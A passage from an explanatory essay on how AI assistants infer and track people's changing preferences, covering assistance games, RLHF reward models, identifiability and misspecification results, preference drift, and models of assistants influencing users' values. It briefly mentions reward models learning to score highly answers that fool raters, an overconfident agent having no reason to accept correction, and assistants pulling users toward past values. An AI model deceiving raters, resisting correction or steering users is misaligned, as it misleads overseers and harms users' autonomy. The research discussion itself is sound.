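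Solving such a game exactly is hard because the agent has to plan over everything it might learn as well as everything it might do. Earlier studies therefore used tiny worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger problem. In its version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible houses. Only the person can see the blueprint. They share a reward of +1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and −1 for each mistake.

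A standard reinforcement learning method failed because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action in a system called AssistanceZero. It trains a neural network to predict the hidden blueprint and the person's next moves, and uses those predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%.

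Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant without being told which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The study also compared eight models of the human player for training assistants. The noisily rational model, the formula at the centre of the field, described people poorly even in a game with blocks. It finished 79% of its house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with it, or with another model that simply pursued the reward, did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

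These results show that an agent can learn a complicated goal by working beside someone. But the researchers had assigned each person a house to build, so they could train the assistant on the correct reward and tell which of the person's moves were mistakes. Nobody has a full description of what Alice wants from the next year, and her wishes may change while the assistant is learning them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for changing preferences, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins.

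### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models apply the formula for noisily rational choice on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

With two options and a beta of 1, the formula for the probability that a rater chooses an answer reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is that answer's score minus the other's. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit that economists fit to consumers' choices. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose it, the same figure as for Alice's dinners. Training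 adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

A reward model trained in this way usually gives each answer a single score, whereas Alice's assistant had a range of beliefs about her. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on such scores gives a language model little reason to find out what a user wants, because it rewards a good-looking reply now rather than a question that would lead to a better reply later. The scores are also based on what raters approved of, so if an answer fools the raters, the reward model learns to score it highly.

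Pooling comparisons can hide differences between raters. Suppose raters compare stew, pasta and curry two at a time, and each dish wins half of its comparisons. The raters might all be indifferent and pick at random, or half might rank stew first, pasta second and curry third while the other half rank them in reverse. Either case would produce the same percentages. Asking each rater to rank all three dishes would distinguish the two cases, because pasta would come first a third of the time among indifferent raters and never among divided ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that comparisons of pairs cannot identify the different types of rater behind them, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

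If the raters really are divided, giving all three dishes equal scores trades one group's preferences off against the other's, although nobody deliberately chose that trade-off. The survey of reinforcement learning for economics describes such a reward model as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining people's interests. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still have no theory of whose preferences count.

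### Opposite preferences can produce the same behaviour

Even if the agent has unlimited data about a person who never makes a mistake, some ambiguity about her preferences remains. If Alice walks through the park every evening to an Indian restaurant, she may like the park, the curry or both. All three explanations predict the same walk until something changes, such as the restaurant moving across town.

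Rawat and Rust give an extreme version. A reward function that gives higher rewards to whatever a person does more often can fit any record of her behaviour perfectly. But it generally differs from her real reward function and may predict the wrong behaviour in new circumstances. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this problem can be solved in theory, because observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect her choices.

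That remedy works only if the agent already knows how the person turns her preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a utility function and a decision procedure that includes all the person's biases and limitations. If Alice orders a vegetarian dinner every time, at least three explanations fit.

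| Explanation | Utility of vegetarian | Utility of meat | How she decides | What she orders | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pursues what she likes | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest utility | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
| She works against what she likes | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest utility | Vegetarian | Meat |
| She acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes vegetarian | Vegetarian | Either |

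A person who maximises *U* and a person who minimises −*U* make the same choices from every menu, because the option with the highest *U* also has the lowest −*U*. Observing more of their choices, even at new restaurants, therefore cannot distinguish them. But an assistant that believed Alice was choosing against her own preferences would bring her meat every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any utility function fits any behaviour, given a suitable decision procedure. Whatever the agent does, there is a utility function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the agent's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

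Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. But simplicity gives little reason to reject the perverse Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the maximiser of *U* into the minimiser of −*U* takes two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language the two explanations are almost equally short.

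The explanation from habit does even better. Any explanation that fits Alice's behaviour also fully describes it, because running the decision procedure on the utility function produces her actions. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. The explanation from habit is that description plus a utility function that is zero everywhere, which adds almost no length. A realistic explanation has to specify how large each of Alice's biases is and when it applies. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include thousands of such details.

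Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last part but don't prove it. That realistic explanations are longer than degenerate ones, such as habit, is their conjecture. But the minus-sign case doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that the agent cannot use simplicity to decide whether to serve Alice's preferences or their exact opposite.

An appeal to evolution doesn't help either. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and the two Alices behave identically, so it would not favour the one who pursues her goals over the one who works against them.

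A person's reasoning could reveal preferences that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from a confident opponent named Bob. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. She makes the same call either way. If we could read her reasoning as we read a computer program, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know what the parts of the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

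Alice's behaviour cannot rule out that she secretly hates every dinner she orders, though hardly anyone will worry about that. It also cannot settle whether she loves the stew she keeps ordering or wants help resisting it, and people take both of those explanations seriously. They call for different dinners, so the agent needs something besides her behaviour to choose between them.

### When the model of human error is wrong

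Designers usually avoid the problem by building in the assumption that people follow one decision procedure, most often noisily rational choice. If that assumption is wrong, more data can make the agent more certain of a false conclusion.

Suppose Alice prefers vegetarian dinners by 1 unit, but the assistant always asks her at nine in the evening, when she is so hungry that she picks meat 73% of the time. Over thirty dinners she orders meat about 22 times and vegetarian about 8 times. The assistant assumes that her errors are random and that her beta is 1. She places 14 more meat orders than vegetarian ones, and each extra order multiplies the odds that she prefers meat by *e*, so the odds reach about 1.2 million to one in favour of the wrong answer. An agent this confident may also have no reason to let her correct it.

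Short-sightedness has a similar effect. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who takes a small reward nearby because she plans only a few steps ahead and doesn't notice a much larger one further off. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, always assuming noisy rationality harmed the agent's inferences far more than the people's irrationality did. Some kinds of irrationality even helped an agent that had the correct model of them. For example, an agent that knows a person's beta can infer how strongly she prefers one dish from how often she picks the other by mistake, whereas if she never slipped, it would learn only which dish she prefers.

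No model of human error will ever be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is often not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank every course of action alike, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated.

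Their theorem about small errors in predicted behaviour covers noisily rational choice and every other model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Under such models, two very different reward functions can produce almost the same behaviour. If Alice prefers vegetarian by 0.01 units, she orders it 50.25% of the time, and if she prefers meat by 0.01 units, she orders vegetarian 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the agent's prediction can therefore reverse the ranking it infers. This mistake would hardly matter to Alice, who barely cares which meal she gets, but the distance measure ignores how much is at stake. The theorem therefore sounds more alarming than it is for choices like this one.

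Another theorem concerns errors about how much less a person values later rewards. Suppose a reward keeps 0.90 of its value for Alice if it arrives one step later, but the agent thinks the figure is 0.91. The agent might consider a reward function that adds a bonus of 9,100 for an action and a penalty of 10,000 one step later. At 0.91 the two cancel exactly, so the agent can't tell from Alice's behaviour whether her reward function includes them. At her true rate of 0.90, they add 100 units to the action's value, far more than her ordinary preference of 1 unit. The bonus and penalty can be arbitrarily large, so even the smallest error about the rate can leave the agent with a reward function unrelated to hers. Skalse and Abate prove the same for small errors about how actions affect the world.

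By contrast, an error about beta alone does not change the ranking in their analysis. An agent that assumes a beta of 1 when the real value is 2 will infer gaps between the options that are twice their true size, but it will still rank the options correctly.

These are worst-case results, so a single bizarre reward function is enough to invalidate a guarantee. An engineer wouldn't reasonably expect Alice's love of lentils to involve bonuses of 9,100 and penalties of 10,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such functions might weaken some of their conclusions, but the designers would then have to be sure they hadn't ruled out the true reward function.

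Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also found that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identified conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better models lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when another holds. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which used several models of bias from psychology, give some support to the hopeful view. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

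The theorems therefore show that an agent can't assume its conclusions are safe just because its model of people is close to correct, but they don't show that inference from behaviour will usually go badly.

### What the agent can add to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that designers may make assumptions about people, which they call "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. People make such assumptions constantly. We often agree about what a friend wanted and where she went wrong, which we could not do from observation alone. A designer might assume that people usually get closer to what they want when they have plenty of time, or that lasting regret is a sign of a mistake. Either assumption would rule out an Alice who works against her own preferences. If she orders stew when she is hungry and curry when she plans ahead, the assumption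 about time also suggests that she prefers curry.

But people disagree about which assumptions are right. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, their subjects disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Psychologists have also found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Some people would call Alice's stew a lapse, and others would call it one of the pleasures of her life. The agent has to adopt one of these views to order dinner, but it would be a mistake to present the result as something it had simply discovered about her.

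Combining several kinds of evidence helps with many ordinary errors. Hunger distorts what Alice orders at nine in the evening, but it needn't distort what she says at breakfast or the corrections she makes to next week's menu. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, with the formula that Jeon and colleagues used. In principle, the agent can multiply the evidence from all of them together. If Alice has ordered vegetarian once and then chooses it in a direct comparison, the agent's belief rises from 0.73 to 0.88, provided her beta is 1 both times and her errors are independent.

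That condition often fails. If Alice is trying to look health-conscious, the same motive will affect her ratings, comparisons and answers, and an agent that treats them as independent evidence will become far too confident. The deeper ambiguity also remains, because speaking is behaviour too. Her saying "I prefer vegetarian" is evidence that she does only if she tends to tell the truth about herself. When her words and her orders conflict, the agent needs a reason from some other source to trust one more than the other.

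Language models are a new source of such reasons. They have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they wanted, complain about their own weakness, regret purchases and give each other advice. That writing contains much of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, in far more detail than any programmer could write down. A language model can recognise that someone who keeps ordering stew at nine in the evening and apologising the next morning may want help resisting it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, human models that drew on recorded play in the Minecraft study produced better assistants than the noisily rational formula did. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building assistance games for chatbots in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant has completed the user's task.

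This makes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem much less serious in everyday cases, where nearly everyone would interpret a person's behaviour the same way. The agent still needs assumptions, which the language model has absorbed from other people. It may apply a common view of temptation to Alice even if she really loves stew and apologises out of politeness. A simulated user can also have errors that are harder to find than a mistaken beta, because no single number in the model represents its theory of human error. To check the model, someone has to compare its interpretation with what Alice really wants, and the only evidence of that is what she does and says.

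## How the agent tells a changed preference from noise

Alice has ordered vegetarian dinners for twenty evenings in a row, and tonight she asks for meat. An assistant that assumes her tastes are fixed has to treat this as noise. One that allows for changing tastes can also consider that she may now prefer meat, but it can't tell from this order alone which explanation is right.

### Why an order might change

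At least six causes, including chance and a new taste, could produce the same meat order, and they lead to different expectations about the following weeks.

| Cause | What happened | What the assistant should expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Alice tapped the wrong dish | Vegetarian orders from tomorrow |
| Mood | She had an exhausting day and wanted a burger | Vegetarian orders once the mood passes, and burgers after other exhausting days |
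| New information | A blood test showed that she is short of iron | Meat until her iron recovers or the test turns out to be wrong |
| New taste | She came to enjoy steak on holiday in Argentina | Meat for as long as the taste lasts, whatever her iron level |
| New value | She no longer thinks it is wrong to eat animals | Meat, and changes outside dinner, such as leather shoes |
| New person | Her brother moved in and uses her account | A mixture of two people's orders |

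If Alice goes back to vegetarian food within a few days, the change was probably a slip or a mood. New information, a new taste and a new value are harder to tell apart, because each can lead to the same dinners for months. The assistant also has to decide which of these changes to follow, and it needs some idea of the cause to do that.

The arrival of new people matters more when an agent serves many of them. Suppose a dinner service has 100 customers, of whom 60 prefer meat and 40 prefer vegetarian food. If 30 of the meat eaters leave and 30 vegetarians join, the majority changes from 60–40 for meat to 70–30 against it, though nobody has changed their mind. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of turnover among the causes of drift in the data that developers use to train language models, since the people who compare answers may differ from one year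 to the next. To tell that no individual's dinner should change, the agent needs a separate record for each person, not just the totals.

### How many surprises it takes

The earlier example, in which Alice orders her preferred kind of dinner 73% of the time, shows how an agent could detect a change. After twenty vegetarian orders, the odds that she prefers vegetarian food are about 485 million to one.

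Suppose she now switches to meat and orders it every evening. An assistant that assumes fixed tastes divides the odds that she prefers vegetarian food by *e* after each order. The odds return to even after twenty meat orders and fall below even only after the twenty-first.

Another assistant assumes that Alice's preference has a 5% chance of switching before each dinner. If *p* is its probability that she prefers vegetarian food, it first changes *p* to 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), and then applies Bayes' rule to her order as before. When *p* is 0.97, the first step lowers it to 0.92 and another vegetarian order raises it back to 0.97, so it stays near 0.97 however many vegetarian dinners she orders. If she then orders meat three times in a row, *p* falls to 0.82, 0.57 and 0.32.

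This assistant detects a change in three dinners instead of 21, but it also raises false alarms. If Alice still prefers vegetarian food, the probability that she orders meat three times in a row is 0.27³, or about 0.02. In a year of dinners, this would happen about five times. Each false alarm does little harm, because the next vegetarian order brings the belief back to 0.58.

| Assumed chance of a switch before each dinner | Belief after 20 vegetarian orders | Meat orders in a row needed to bring it below one half | Chance of that many slips in a row |
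|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | 21 | About 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 0.994 | 4 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1 | 0.27 |

The right row depends on how often Alice's preference really changes. A 5% chance per dinner amounts to about 18 changes a year. If her preference changes only once a year, the assistant will have several false alarms for each real change.

The assistant could instead wait for more evidence. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) describes methods for preferences that change abruptly and stay stable in between. One method detects a change by comparing averages between windows of observations. In a simple version for Alice, the assistant would wait ten dinners and report a change if she ordered vegetarian food at three or fewer of them. This gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time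 if she still prefers vegetarian food, and catches the change 73% of the time if she has switched.

### Estimating noise and change together

The assistant can also learn how changeable Alice's preferences are, though this is hard. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) studies the problem in people and animals. It distinguishes volatility, which is how fast the true value changes, from stochasticity, which is how much single observations scatter around that value. Both produce surprises, but a learner should revise its estimate more when volatility is high and less when stochasticity is high.

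Their starting point is a standard method called the Kalman filter, which moves an estimate by a fraction of each surprise:

fraction = (*w* + *v*) ÷ (*w* + *v* + *s*)

Here *w* is the learner's current uncertainty about the true value, *v* is volatility and *s* is stochasticity, all measured as variances. Suppose the assistant expects Alice to rate a dinner 7 and she rates it 3. If *v* is 1 and *s* is 2, *w* settles at 1 and the fraction is 2/4, so the estimate falls to 5. If *s* is 12 instead, *w* settles at 3 and the fraction is 4/16, so the estimate falls only to 6.

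When the agent knows neither *v* nor *s*, the order of the observations helps it tell them apart. Volatility makes consecutive outcomes more alike, and stochasticity makes them less alike. Alice chose stew over curry at 27 of her first thirty dinners and 3 of her last thirty. Her consecutive dinners match about 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for an indifferent person.

In Piray and Daw's simulations, a learner that cannot detect one of these causes attributes its effects to the other. They suggest that something like this happens in anxiety disorders, where a person may mistake random bad outcomes for a change in the world. An assistant that underestimates how often Alice slips would similarly mistake odd orders for changes in her taste. The assistant that pooled all sixty dinners made the opposite mistake and treated a real change as noise.

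### How steady people's answers are

Knowing how often people contradict themselves without changing their minds helps an agent judge whether someone's preference has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this for choices about who should receive a kidney. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes, and chose one from each pair. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, which were on average about two days apart.

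When people saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Noisily rational choice predicts this, because people should change their answers more often when two options are close in utility. At a beta of 1, a rate of 20% corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.4 units, and a rate of 6% to a gap of about 2.8. Alice, with a gap of 1, is a little less consistent than these participants.

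The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and measured how well that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then grouped people by whether their answers and their models were stable. 147 people were stable on both measures, and 153 were unstable on both. An AI model trained on some of one person's choices and tested on others had an error rate that was 0.16 higher on average for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 0.05.

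Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 20% of the time. Differences between a person's session models don't prove that she changed, because two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will disagree somewhat even if her reasoning stays the same. The least stable group provides stronger evidence of change. In three out of four tests, the models' errors for these people increased with the number of choices since training, which constant noise would not cause.

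Even when people did change, their choices didn't show why. Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and fallen back on whatever was easiest to compare, or worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should generally ignore the effects of fatigue and follow the results of reflection, but the two can produce the same choices. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. The study lasted at most a couple of weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence of how a doctor's judgement, or Alice's appetite, might change over a year.

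### Giving recent evidence more weight

Most methods for tracking preference drift give older evidence less weight, without trying to identify the cause of the drift. Son and colleagues apply this to language models trained directly on people's comparisons of answers. Standard training gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, and in effect treats a change of preference as a labelling mistake. Their method multiplies a comparison's weight by gamma, a number less than 1, once for each time step since it was made.

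With a gamma of 0.95, last night's dinner has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and the one thirty dinners earlier 0.21. If the assistant applies these weights to Alice's sixty dinners, its estimate of how often she now chooses stew falls from 50% to about 24%, assuming her stews are spread evenly within each half. That is still above her actual current rate of 10%. A gamma of 0.8 would bring the estimate to about 10%, but last night's dinner would have a fifth of the total weight, so one unusual choice could move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

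Choosing gamma therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the assumed chance of a switch. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) applies recency weighting to people who are adapting to a robot, and notes that this weighting can reduce errors from drift but not those from noisy observations.

Son and colleagues derive a suitable value for a simplified class of models:

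gamma = 1 − √(*B* ÷ (*d* × *T*))

*B* is an upper limit on the total drift, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and *T* is the number of time steps. With 4 quantities, 100 steps and a drift of at most 1, gamma is 0.95. If the limit on drift is 4, gamma falls to 0.9. Using the formula requires knowing *B*, but nobody knows in advance how much Alice will change. Data is also less useful when preferences change. The method's guaranteed limit on lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Standard limits for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as much.

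The researchers tested the method on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with simulated drift. In one set of tests, one automated judge labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones. When the switch was recent and affected most of the comparisons, the method predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than standard training. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, and the method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences stayed the same, it was as accurate as standard methods. In some tests, though, the researchers chose gamma using the date they had introduced the change, which wouldn't be available in real use. The exact value may not matter much, since any gamma from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy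 in a smaller synthetic test.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A single gamma makes the assistant forget everything about Alice at the same rate. If she starts eating meat, her old vegetarian orders become misleading, but she is still allergic to peanuts and still wants dinner before her evening shift. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that tries to forget selectively. It tracks how confident it is about different aspects of what users want, and keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error is larger than that average, the system becomes less confident about the features involved and more likely to try alternatives. Its confidence about everything else stays the same.

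In a test, the method chose among answers from 21 language models for 1,500 users whose preferences had been artificially shifted. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as a system that always picks the answer it currently predicts is best.

The system reacts very quickly. Its new average is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error, so an error of 0.8 raises an average of 0.1 to 0.59. A slip would have the same effect as a real change. But a false alarm does little harm, because the system responds by experimenting rather than concluding that the user's preferences have reversed.

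When the assistant chooses the dinners, it has to experiment sometimes, because it sees only how Alice reacts to what it orders. If she is still fairly content with lentils but would now enjoy steak more, her reactions to lentils may never reveal this. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of experimenting is best for both stable and changing preferences. A high rate wastes dinners while her tastes are stable, and a low rate delays the discovery that they have changed. *PREFER* (2026) found something similar when it tested two versions of a system that summarises product reviews on a simulated user whose interest moved from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions lagged behind the change, but the one that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better.

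Moods and seasons cause a different problem for methods that favour recent evidence. If Alice wants stew every winter, an assistant with a gamma of 0.95 will have forgotten this by the following November. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats steady drift, periodic variation and recurring states separately, so that old evidence can become useful again when an earlier state returns. Under steady drift, it corrects each old observation for the drift since then. If Alice's rating of stew has been falling by 0.1 a week, an 8 from ten weeks ago counts as a 7 today. It still gives older ratings less weight, because the correction becomes less reliable with age.

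### Changes that people don't announce

An assistant that talks with Alice has evidence beyond her orders. She may mention her blood test weeks before she orders any meat. Recency weighting wouldn't connect the two, because she doesn't mention dinner in her message.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested in *HorizonBench* whether language models can make this kind of inference. They first measured how often life events change people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these moves may be noise, since people don't always rate things consistently.

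The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice but never says so. Models had to choose which of five replies a user would now like best. For users whose preferences had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. When the models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, which means that much of the difficulty came from using such a long history.

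A smaller test with newer models gives clearer evidence that models fail to update. Given only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. By contrast, the models in the main study did worse when given only the ten most recent messages. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 43%.

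Three annotators saw a user's old preference and what she had said about the event. In 87% of 60 cases, at least two of them chose the intended new preference. But every case involved a simulated user whose preference had changed. In the study of real people, more than four-fifths of events produced no change large enough for the researchers to count, so an assistant that switched Alice to a new preference after every important event would usually be wrong.

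The assistant would often do better to ask. Suppose, as before, that a question lowers Alice's utility by 0.1 units and that the right kind of dinner gives her 1 unit more than the wrong kind. After twenty vegetarian orders, the assistant that allows for a 5% chance of a switch assigns a probability of 0.92 to her wanting vegetarian food at the next dinner. A truthful answer would add only 0.08 units on average, less than the question takes away, so the assistant shouldn't ask. After a single meat order, the probability for the following dinner falls to 0.78. An answer would now add 0.22 units, so the assistant should ask at once instead of waiting for two more surprises. It can also ask whether she wants meat just for tonight, which would distinguish a mood from a lasting change far sooner than her orders would. This works only if Alice knows the answer, and people don't always know whether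 a new taste will last.

### When the assistant slows its user down

So far, Alice's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant. But if she talks to it every day, its suggestions may affect her preferences, and those suggestions reflect what she used to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), models this effect. The assistant in the model has an outdated picture of what the user wants, but it isn't trying to steer them.

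The model represents the user's values, the assistant's picture of them, and the values that would suit current conditions as three points in the same space. At each step, the assistant's picture moves a fraction lambda of the way towards the user's values. The user's values move a fraction, called the learning weight, of the way towards the values that would suit current conditions. The assistant also pulls the user's values a fraction alpha of the way towards its picture of them. The paper calls alpha "alignment strength", but in practice it measures the assistant's influence on the user. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of other people.

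Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and the user and the assistant now follow at that speed. The assistant moves by lambda times its distance behind the user, so that distance must be *v*/lambda. With the paper's default lambda of 0.1, the distance is 10*v*.

With the default learning weight of 0.05, the world pulls the user forward at each step by 0.05 times her distance behind it. Without the assistant's pull, she stays 20*v* behind. With the default alpha of 0.1, the assistant pulls her back by 0.1 × 10*v*, or *v*. To keep moving forward at *v*, she then needs a pull of 2*v* from the world, which means she must be 40*v* behind, twice as far as without the assistant. If each step is a week, her values suit the world of 40 weeks ago instead of 20.

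| Alpha (assistant's pull) | Lambda (assistant's learning rate) | Assistant's lag behind the user | User's lag behind the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10*v* | 20*v* |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10*v* | 40*v* |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 10*v* | 100*v* |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2*v* | 24*v* |

The user may not notice that she is falling behind. The distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them is 10*v* in each of the first three rows, so the assistant seems to understand her equally well whether she is 20*v* or 100*v* behind. In the model, people use the assistant less only if its picture differs from their own values. They therefore keep using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

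A strong pull also slows recovery from a sudden change. The model's equations imply that, late in recovery, the user closes half of the remaining gap every 14 steps without the assistant's pull, every 32 steps with the default settings, and every 89 steps if alpha is 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 users, users took much longer to regain 90% of their earlier utility when alpha was above 0.25 and lambda was below 0.1. In a separate 150-step simulation, strongly influenced users stayed far from the values that suited the new conditions. The paper's stability theorem implies that these users would eventually recover if conditions stopped changing, although the paper describes them as trapped.

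The effect can also spread to the conditions themselves. In one extension of the model, institutions gradually adapt to people's average values. If they close 5% of the gap at each step, conditions change half as fast as they would under outside forces alone, and a third as fast with the default assistants. People who are slow to change hold back their institutions, which then give them less reason to change. The assistants therefore cause a form of lock-in by delaying these changes.

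These figures come from a model with default settings chosen by the modellers, not from measurements of people. The larger lags depend mainly on the assumption that an assistant pulls people towards their own past. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's views, but these don't establish that the pull is towards the past. In one, conversations with an AI moved people away from what they had believed, reducing their belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with an effect that lasted at least two months. The model also gives the pull no benefit that could make up for the delay, so less pull is unsurprisingly always better under steady drift.

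Another assumption is that it is good for the user to adopt whatever preferences conditions favour. The paper acknowledges that this can be wrong. If society were abandoning protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might do some good.

The assistant's lag of *v*/lambda depends on much less. Its update is a form of recency weighting, with gamma equal to 1 − lambda, and any such estimate trails behind a person who keeps moving in one direction. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its pull and learn faster when its user is far from what conditions require. In their simulations, reducing the pull alone left the assistant's estimate stuck near the old values, while doing both let it catch up. But their formulas use the distance between the user's values and the ideal ones, which no assistant can observe directly, so designers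 would need a substitute. Learning faster also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. With a lambda of 0.5, half of the assistant's estimate of Alice's values would come from her last action, even if that was a slip.

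## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose the assistant knows exactly what Alice preferred in January, what she prefers now and what she will prefer in December, and can predict how each dinner would change her tastes. It may still not know what to order. In January, Alice was worried about her health, so she asked the assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. In June, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. She was sincere both times, and knowing more about her preferences wouldn't settle which instruction the assistant should follow.

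Carroll, Foote and three colleagues, including Stuart Russell, begin with much the same story in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They assume that the agent already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how its own actions would affect them, so any remaining difficulty must come from the goal itself.

### A model in which rewards can change

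Researchers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, written theta. Theta includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she would score the agent's actions, because current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate these. Each value of theta has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change theta as well as the outside world.

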